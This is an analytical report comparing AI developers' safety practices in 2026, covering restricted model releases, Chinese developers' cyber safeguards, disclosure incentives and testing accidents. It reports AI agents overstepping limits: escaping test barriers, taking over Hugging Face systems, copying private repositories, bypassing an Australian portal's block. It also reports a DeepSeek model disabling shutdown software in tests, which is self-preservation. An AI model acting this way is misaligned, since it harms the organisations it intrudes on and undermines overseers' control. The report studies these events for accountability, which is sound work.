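Google was a launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so it knew Anthropic's approach firsthand. Fairwind resembles Glasswing in its purpose and in the kinds of organisation it admits, but that does not show that Google copied it. Security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before publishing them, and a company with a model skilled at hacking could easily arrive at the same idea on its own.

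Google may have restricted Argon only because its rivals had restricted their models, or its own test results may have led it to do so regardless. The known dates fit both explanations. Google DeepMind's index dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to 19 February, almost seven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Google probably knew its own models were getting better at hacking before Anthropic set an example. Its restrictions came later. In July it offered a specialised security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, only as a limited pilot, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here*. That was before OpenAI's warning about Astra in August but more than three months after Glasswing began.

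Internal documents could settle whether Google was imitating other developers when it restricted Argon. An email from the summer proposing that Google copy Glasswing would be good evidence of imitation, as would a plan for an open launch that executives changed after seeing what Anthropic or OpenAI did. A plan for vetted access written before 7 April would suggest that Google decided independently.

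Outsiders can also compare versions of Google's safety framework. Google DeepMind lists version 3.0 from September 2025 and version 3.1 from 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic's announcement. If version 3.0 already called for limiting access to models with strong hacking skills, Google did not need Anthropic's example. A provision that first appeared in version 3.1 would suggest imitation more strongly, although ten days is a short time for a large company to revise such a document.

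If Google copied Glasswing, its safety concern could still be sincere, since a company can copy a precaution because it thinks the precaution is sensible. Copying would also show that one company's restraint can spread to others, as CSET thought Anthropic intended with the first Claude. But it would make the restriction weaker evidence about Google's own culture, because by September a company that skipped this precaution risked looking careless beside its rivals.

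Whether Meta was following Anthropic's example depends on what Zuckerberg meant by Muse. If he meant Muse Spark, which came out in April, a delay of several months must have begun before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and cannot have been a response to it. If he meant the personal agent, Meta could have been following Anthropic, but only the date of Meta's decision would show whether it was.

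## What the absence of a published restriction shows: xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers

On 14 August 2026, a month before Google and Meta announced their restrictions, the Beijing company Z.ai said it would wait two weeks before letting anyone download its new model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. By December, three other Chinese developers, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, had said they had reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a fourth, DeepSeek, had published rules under which it might withhold its strongest models from download.

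These announcements make it harder to divide developers into cautious American ones and silent foreign ones. A developer that published no restriction may have done so for any of four reasons: its model was not capable enough to need one, its tests did not reveal a danger, it chose not to restrict the model, or it restricted the model without saying so.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 during the delay, and only in controlled environments. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* confirms that Z.ai released the weights after about two weeks. Z.ai had announced the delay in advance, with a reason and an end date, so it counts as a published decision to restrict release.

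GLM-5.3 was weaker at attack than the American models by Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests attack development, it scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. Z.ai delayed a model that was, on these figures, less skilled at attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on public sale in July. Z.ai was not necessarily more cautious than OpenAI, though. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could remove its safeguards, while OpenAI could keep filters around Sol, so a lower level of skill would justify the same concern.

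Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model on hacking tasks, while the company's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, describes its hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed "faster than we expected". Both accounts can be true if Z.ai wanted some improvement and got more than it had planned.

The announcement also served as advertising, because it put GLM-5.3 beside Anthropic's restricted model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January and planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. That kind of attention was worth a two-week delay. Z.ai also appears to have used the delay for security work. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before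 the release. The model's page describes in detail how Z.ai measured hacking skill, but not what those reviews found or changed.

### Models trained to be worse at attacking

The other Chinese developers acted earlier in a model's life.

| Developer and model | Announced | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | August | Delayed the weights for two weeks |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Deliberately reduced the model's attack skills |
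| Tencent, Hy4 | November | Limited cybersecurity training to defence |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | November | Removed material on attacks from the training data; did not release the weights |
| DeepSeek, future models | December | Set conditions for releasing weights |

Singh's *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (2026) reports that Alibaba sorted its training data by purpose, keeping material on detecting and repairing flaws and removing material on attacks. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its own experts reviewed the model and found it better at defence and safer against offensive use. Alibaba named no outside reviewer in that statement.

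If a model never learned to carry out attacks, the developer has no such function to remove, so these cases fit the definition of a restricted release only loosely. A count of withheld models would leave them out. But if such training works, it may protect the public for longer than a two-week delay. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but cannot eliminate the risk.

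Alibaba probably kept Qwen4-Max's weights private mainly for commercial reasons rather than for safety. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, traces the practice to September 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3-Max without weights. Its leading models had stayed closed since then, though it still offered smaller ones for download. Alibaba wanted $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and a customer who can run the best Qwen model on its own servers has less need to rent Alibaba's. DeepSeek's delay of a model in August 2025 also had a cause other than safety. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) attributes it to a failed attempt to train the model on Chinese chips.

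Government pressure is a serious rival explanation for the autumn announcements. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and the draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Under such rules, a company that sells abroad would have good reason to announce that its model is poor at these attacks. Tencent and Alibaba made their announcements the following month. Z.ai announced its delay two months before the proposal, so the proposal can't have caused the delay, although officials may have raised the subject privately.

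Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a major AI conference in Shanghai, says that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules rather than as a research priority of their own. If so, their behaviour should change when the rules do, regardless of company culture.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) calls it a risk-management framework. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek places each model at one of three levels in each area, which Inc. Russia describes as follows:

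- L1 models are behind the best open-weight models. DeepSeek can release their weights after routine checks.
- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight models but are behind the best closed ones. They need a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may release them in stages.
- L3 models match or beat the best closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek must show a sufficient safety margin before releasing the weights. Otherwise it can delay the model, substitute another version or limit some of its abilities.

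DeepSeek will test models it is considering releasing for download with its online service's filters switched off, because a downloaded copy would not have them. It will assess the online service separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that DeepSeek could therefore approve a model for its online service and still refuse to publish the weights. The policy did not end downloads of any existing model.

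DeepSeek's levels compare a model with its rivals and do not measure how much harm it could do. A model that qualifies as L3 today could be L1 in a year without becoming any safer, if other companies release the weights of better ones. OpenAI's "Critical" level, by contrast, does not change when a competitor releases a stronger model. DeepSeek's approach is defensible, since a model adds little danger when attackers can already download a stronger one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next easier to justify.

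DeepSeek also promised the public less than publishing the policy might suggest. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news article, quotes the requirement that the analysis of an L3 model end with an "internally documented" safety margin. Outsiders may therefore learn that DeepSeek has kept a model's weights private without learning why.

### What xAI and Mistral have published

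Elon Musk's company xAI had a written safety policy before 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies, including xAI but not the French developer Mistral or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The list predates Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy in February. Mistral signed the EU code of practice, which requires a safety framework, so it may have one that METR did not count.

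xAI's policy matters for the maturity explanation. If xAI does not announce restrictions, the reason cannot be that it has no written procedure. It might be that its thresholds are high, that its tests don't show a model crossing them, or that nobody enforces the policy. Musk also joined Amodei and Altman in September in calling for slower development, so a company's leader can speak publicly about danger while its release decisions remain obscure.

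In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These three and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. Z.ai, the only other Chinese developer in the index, was not among the non-respondents, and a month later it announced that it was delaying GLM-5.3. One would expect this if some companies are more willing to talk about safety than others, but one company is weak evidence.

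### How far behind the models are

A developer may announce no restriction simply because its model doesn't need one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models on hacking and estimated in July that they were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

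The other kind was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and because a model can stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

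Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. After the same lag, open-weight models would reach its level between August and November. Chinese developers began to announce restrictions at almost exactly that time, as the capability explanation predicts. We could then infer little about their culture from their earlier silence.

The match is less exact than the dates suggest. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump. GLM-5.3 was still about 20 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was further behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American evaluation that placed Kimi K3 far below the leading American models at carrying out attacks, although ahead of GLM-5.2.

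A model can also be dangerous without being the best. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Price also affects the risk. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 times as many attempts with V4-Pro as with Opus.

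### Tests that developers keep private

When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in late 2025, the system card mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for this but conceded that it might have run tests without publishing the results. Some months earlier, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had cited a person familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek did test its models for "frontier risks". The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such findings. One anonymous source can't establish that the tests were any good, but the report shows why a system card that mentions no safety tests is poor evidence that the company ran none.

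Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* cites an October report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6 percent (about 31) of 857 models from leading Chinese developers. The count gives small experimental models the same weight as flagships, so it probably overstates how often safety results are missing for the most important models.

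Chinese institutions also test models without naming the ones that fail. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a state research institute, found high risks in Chinese models but reported most of the results anonymously. A developer and an official body may therefore both know about a problem that the public can't connect to any product.

Independent testers can fill some of the gap after a release. In October, Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public service, without funding or special access from the company. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in 39 percent of tests, the model responded to a warning of imminent shutdown by disabling the software meant to shut it down. That fell to 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise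 that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. Findings like this also come too late to stop the release of an open model's weights.

### What a developer of open weights can restrict

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer vet, monitor or ban users. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

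Developers can delay releasing open weights or restrict access beforehand, but they cannot recall the weights once released. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* reports that Altman gave this as a reason for delaying OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025, telling followers that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and, in the meantime, gave vetted users access to the model on servers it controlled. Its licence also requires a security review for some large companies that host the model for others, although criminals can ignore the licence.

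*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models' strongest hacking functions. Google's restriction on Argon was about as short as Z.ai's, but Google could have closed access again if it had found a problem in the third week. Z.ai could not do the same because people were already downloading GLM-5.3 by then. The model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face later showed more than 410,000 downloads in one month.

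These companies have commercial reasons both to release a model's weights and to keep them private. Open weights made DeepSeek popular, and Inc. Russia observes that customers who want to run a model on their own machines could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot if DeepSeek stopped releasing its weights. But customers who stayed would depend more on DeepSeek's paid service, which could increase its revenue. An outsider would need a developer's sales figures to know whether it expected to lose users or gain revenue by keeping a model's weights private.

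### Two equally willing developers

The earlier four-step calculation varied only the quality of a developer's tests. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers A and B are equally willing to restrict a dangerous model, but A builds stronger models, tests them better and is more likely to publish its decisions.

| Step | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the dangerous capability | 0.9 | 0.3 |
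| Tests detect it | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The developer restricts the model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The developer publishes the decision | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| All four | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Developer A publishes a restriction twelve times as often as developer B. Differences in capability account for a factor of 3, differences in testing for 1.8, and differences in publication for 2.25. None of the gap comes from willingness to restrict.

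The same numbers also show why developers publish nothing about a model. B publishes nothing about 97 percent of its models. In 72 percent of those cases the model lacks the capability, in another 15 percent B's tests missed it, and in only 8 percent B found the danger and released the model without restriction. A publishes nothing about a smaller share of its models, about 64 percent, but in 64 percent of those cases it knew about the danger and released the model anyway, though it may have added other safeguards. If the figures are at all realistic, an unexplained launch from a capable developer with good tests is more worrying than one from a weaker developer, although weaker developers tend to draw more public criticism.

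### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where sellers know more than buyers. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers should take a seller's silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and any seller can prove its quality at no cost. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers pay for average quality, 50, so sellers above 50 gain by disclosing theirs. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and so on until only the worst have any reason to keep quiet.

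Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this process stops early if disclosure is costly. If disclosure costs 15, a seller of quality 30 who discloses keeps 30 minus 15, or 15. If everyone below 30 stays silent, buyers pay that group's average quality, which is also 15, so the seller gains nothing by disclosing. Sellers below 30 are better off silent, including some whose goods are decent. When quality is spread evenly, as it is here, the cut-off is twice the cost of disclosure.

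Another reason, which Ronald Dye added in 1985, is that some sellers have nothing to disclose. Buyers can't tell a seller who is hiding something from one who never checked, so if half of all sellers don't know their own quality, the cut-off in this example is about 41 even when disclosure is free.

All of this applies to AI developers. DeepSeek may have had good results for V3.2, bad results or none, and readers could not tell which. Publishing results can also harm a developer commercially. The American government's interventions in June showed that a model's reputation for being dangerous could interrupt its sales, and under China's draft export rules, a developer that called its model world-leading might lose the right to offer it abroad. Developers changed their announcements in response. Z.ai warned in August that its model was dangerously capable, whereas Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba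 announced in the autumn that their models had become less dangerously capable.

Grossman's and Milgrom's argument also requires buyers to penalize companies for silence, and many of DeepSeek's evidently don't. Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service for comparing and using AI models, in the week after its release. DeepSeek's customers may care more about price than about harm to strangers. A company with such customers can keep quiet about safety even when it has good news.

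### The developers' own defence

Mistral told AFP that the Future of Life Institute's framework does not suit its approach to developing models. The objection is reasonable where a rating gives credit for monitoring users or withdrawing access, which a developer cannot do once other people are running its model. Such a rating may also miss the safety benefits of letting researchers examine the weights directly. DeepSeek makes a similar case in its framework, citing the value of open weights for research, competition and independent safety checks.

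But Mistral's objection does not explain why it left the survey unanswered. A company can publish test results and say who approves a release whether or not it lets people download the model. DeepSeek's December policy shows that a developer can design thresholds and tests for open-weight models.

Z.ai defends open release on different grounds, arguing that maintainers of free software and small security teams need strong defensive tools as much as the large organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI select. An incident in July gives this argument some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.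 Attackers can also download the model as easily as defenders can.

Some of the people Asia Society spoke to blamed weak testing at Chinese laboratories on American limits on chip exports, which they said leave less computing capacity for it. A shortage could well reduce the number of tests a company runs, but it wouldn't prevent the company from publishing the results.

Supporters of open models also question the motives of the companies that warn against them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that David Sacks and others argue that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if their cheaper rivals had to keep their weights private. But AISI, which sells no models, agrees with Amodei that a developer cannot withdraw open weights.

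## How quickly four companies disclosed similar incidents

When a developer announces no restriction, outsiders rarely know whether it had one to announce. The testing accidents of 2026 allow a fairer comparison, because all four companies had something to report. During tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Anthropic published its first cases six days after finding them. Google disclosed nothing for about seven weeks, until a newspaper asked. OpenAI announced one break-in a day after tracing it to its own models, but took a month to tell the Australian government about another.

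Disclosing an accident takes more candour than disclosing a decision to restrict a release. A company that withholds a dangerous model may look responsible, but one whose model breaks into someone else's network looks careless, so it has more reason to keep quiet.

### A shared testing error

Most of the incidents had the same cause. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests models for several developers by asking the models to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The simulation was meant to be offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet, and models from all four companies reached real systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had one case in which the fictional target shared its name with a real organisation, so their models may have been attempting the same exercise.

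According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its worst case involved Claude Opus 4.7, which took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an anonymous source who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed another company's internal systems.

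The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious and happened during a test that OpenAI ran itself, without Irregular. Trying to find the answers to the test, OpenAI's agents got around the barriers blocking their internet access, took control of part of Hugging Face's working systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

### From the event to the announcement

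| Incident | Event | Company learned of it | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still to reach | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Unknown | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Unknown | Late July | Unknown | 5 August |
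| Google | May | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

How quickly a company discovers an incident depends mainly on its monitoring, which is part of safety maturity, but how soon it then publishes depends more on whether it wants others to know, which is closer to culture.

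Monitoring was poor at every company. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest April incident, and admits it would have found the problem sooner by watching the test logs in real time. It took even longer to find the January case. It explains that its July search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts. Google learned of its incidents from Irregular at least two months after they happened.

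OpenAI had warnings well before the Hugging Face break-in. It acknowledges in its technical report that in late May one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff shut down an internal system after finding that agents had taken control of it. Hacking tests resumed two days later, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

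Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. Staff noticed the danger, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp its significance. That could reflect a culture in which bad news does not reliably reach leaders, or the lack of a rule on when on-call staff should alert their superiors. OpenAI published these details itself, which is evidence that it was candid after the event.

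The companies published most of the cases within about a week of learning about them. A post by OpenAI (2026) on 4 August covered the case it had learned of from Irregular six days earlier, and another that the UK AI Security Institute had reported to it the day before, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had gone outside the bounds of a test. Ynet's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* gives only the month in which Anthropic discovered its fourth case, so the delay could have been anywhere from nine days to more than five weeks.

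### Who forced the disclosures

| Incident | Who found it | What prompted publication | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face had already announced the attack | The test, then all work on the model mainly responsible |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Anthropic | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure | All of Anthropic's hacking tests |
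| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Irregular | Notice from Irregular | Irregular's tests |
| Meta | Apparently Irregular | A report in The Information | No pause announced |
| Google | Irregular | A Wall Street Journal inquiry | No pause announced |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | OpenAI | The Australian government's announcement | No pause announced |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Anthropic | Its own review | No further pause announced |

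OpenAI had little choice but to disclose its role in the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face had announced an attack by AI agents on 16 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it would probably have identified OpenAI soon anyway.

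Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and that it found six in which Claude had entered real systems. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic could have told them privately without disclosing the incidents publicly, although they or Irregular might have revealed them.

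It also had something to gain by publishing quickly, because its accident was milder than OpenAI's. It pointed out in its post that Claude, unlike OpenAI's models, had not broken out of a closed environment.

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), after The Information broke the story (Fortune, 2026). Meta had probably known for only about a week, so it may have been preparing its own announcement. In its statement, Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic had the same contractor and the same kind of error, but wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

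The companies also differed in what they stopped. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, as soon as it saw transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet and a day before it identified the incidents. OpenAI stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It separately paused training of newer models for two weeks. Meta and Google announced no pause, but Irregular suspended the tests in which OpenAI's models had got out, and that suspension may also have covered their tests.

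Anthropic planned to give its outside reviewer wider access than OpenAI gave its own. It intended to share all the transcripts with METR, and found its fourth incident while collecting them, before METR's review began. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but Fortune (2026) reports that it limited their review to roughly the week of the break-in. They did not examine a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

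### Google's reasons for saying nothing

Google thought the incidents did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its software. Google notified the authorities and made sure that the three companies knew. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* gives no date for either.

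Private notice gives the affected companies a chance to repair their systems, which is what they most need. But it leaves other developers and their contractors unaware of a mistake they might be making too. The comparison with a bug bounty is weak, because a company that runs one invites strangers to look for flaws, and there is no sign that these three had invited Gemini.

One of Anthropic's models also stopped by itself after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic published the case anyway and wrote that the model "went further before stopping than we would want". Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini had "acted appropriately". The companies judged similar behaviour by different standards, which is better evidence of a difference in safety culture than how long each took to publish.

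Disclosure also brought political pressure. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays a Guardian report, mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures by asking companies to suspend AI development. Google avoided that pressure for seven weeks. Twelve days after confirming the incidents, it restricted Gemini 4 Argon and announced the restriction the same day. Google was quicker to publicise a precaution than to admit an accident, so a published decision to restrict a model is weak evidence that a company is candid in general.

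### OpenAI and the Australian portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine on an Australian government website, which publishes statistics for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI said the information it accessed consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, and it found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister considered the impact relatively minor.

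OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during the review it had begun after the Hugging Face incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The company emailed a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

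Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

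The delay looks more like the result of a missing procedure than of concealment, since a company trying to hide the breach would not have sent that email. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies those affected immediately, even if it has only partial information, and had reported a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. If the maturity explanation is right, disclosure should improve like this once a company adopts a rule. But OpenAI was also facing a parliamentary inquiry by then, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* describes its need to repair relations with the government.

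Outside pressure explains the different speeds of OpenAI's two disclosures better than its culture does. Its culture can hardly have changed much between 21 July, when it announced the Hugging Face incident, and 11 August, when it found the Australian one. But Hugging Face had already announced a severe attack, while the Australian government had noticed nothing and the harm in that incident was small.

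OpenAI was less open about another episode that summer, when its agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers who discovered the posts found that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that its employees had probably known. OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" only after the researchers published their findings in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI's defence that the industry had no clear standard for reporting it. That is a fair point about borderline cases. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory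 reporting.

### Why this is not a clean experiment

The incidents differed in severity. Hugging Face lost control of part of its working systems, while Google reported no damage, so some difference in disclosure speed would be reasonable even between equally candid companies. Severity does not explain the whole pattern, however, because OpenAI quickly published the case from Irregular's test, in which its model had entered a single website.

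The cases also influenced one another. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and says it had informed all the relevant developers by the end of the month, so Anthropic's review probably brought the Meta and Google incidents to light. After Anthropic named Irregular publicly on 30 July, reporters could ask which other developers had used the firm, which may have hurried OpenAI and Meta. Google faced the same risk of exposure and still waited, which makes its silence more significant. By then it had also seen how the public received its rivals' admissions, which OpenAI could not have known in July.

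Companies that search harder have more to disclose. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic eventually extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond the four. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a similar review. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they had admitted would penalise this work and reward a company that waited to hear from its contractor. The public list is also incomplete, since OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, far more than it has described publicly.

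## Anthropic drops its pause pledge in February 2026 and delays training in November

Following one company over time is another way to test the explanations. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. In November it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

A company's culture rarely changes much in nine months, so if Anthropic became less cautious in February and more cautious by November, more likely causes are its lead over rivals, its finances, the summer's incidents and the demands of its staff. But Anthropic may not have changed its mind, because it withdrew a promise in February and reported an action in November, and a company that wants to be careful but doesn't want to be bound by a promise could do both.

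### A promise that depends on being ahead

Anthropic loosened its pause pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new wording, under which Anthropic will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The old pledge also had exceptions, and Anthropic had already widened them once. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces the pledge's earlier versions.

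| Version of the policy | When Anthropic could relax its restrictions |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments |
| October 2024 and May 2025 | When another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

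The 2025 exception depended on a rival behaving badly, whereas the February condition, as Axios quotes it, depends only on Anthropic's position in the race. A rival that was equally capable and equally careful would therefore be enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

In the May 2025 version, Anthropic reasoned that if another developer was already creating the danger, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The February condition seems to rest on the similar idea that a company level with its rivals would lose its place by stopping and prevent very little. Both reasons concern competitors, so the change is the most direct evidence from 2026 that competitive pressure can alter a written safety policy. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the companies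 give in to such incentives, but he found Anthropic the most striking case because its people "always talk such a big game about safety".

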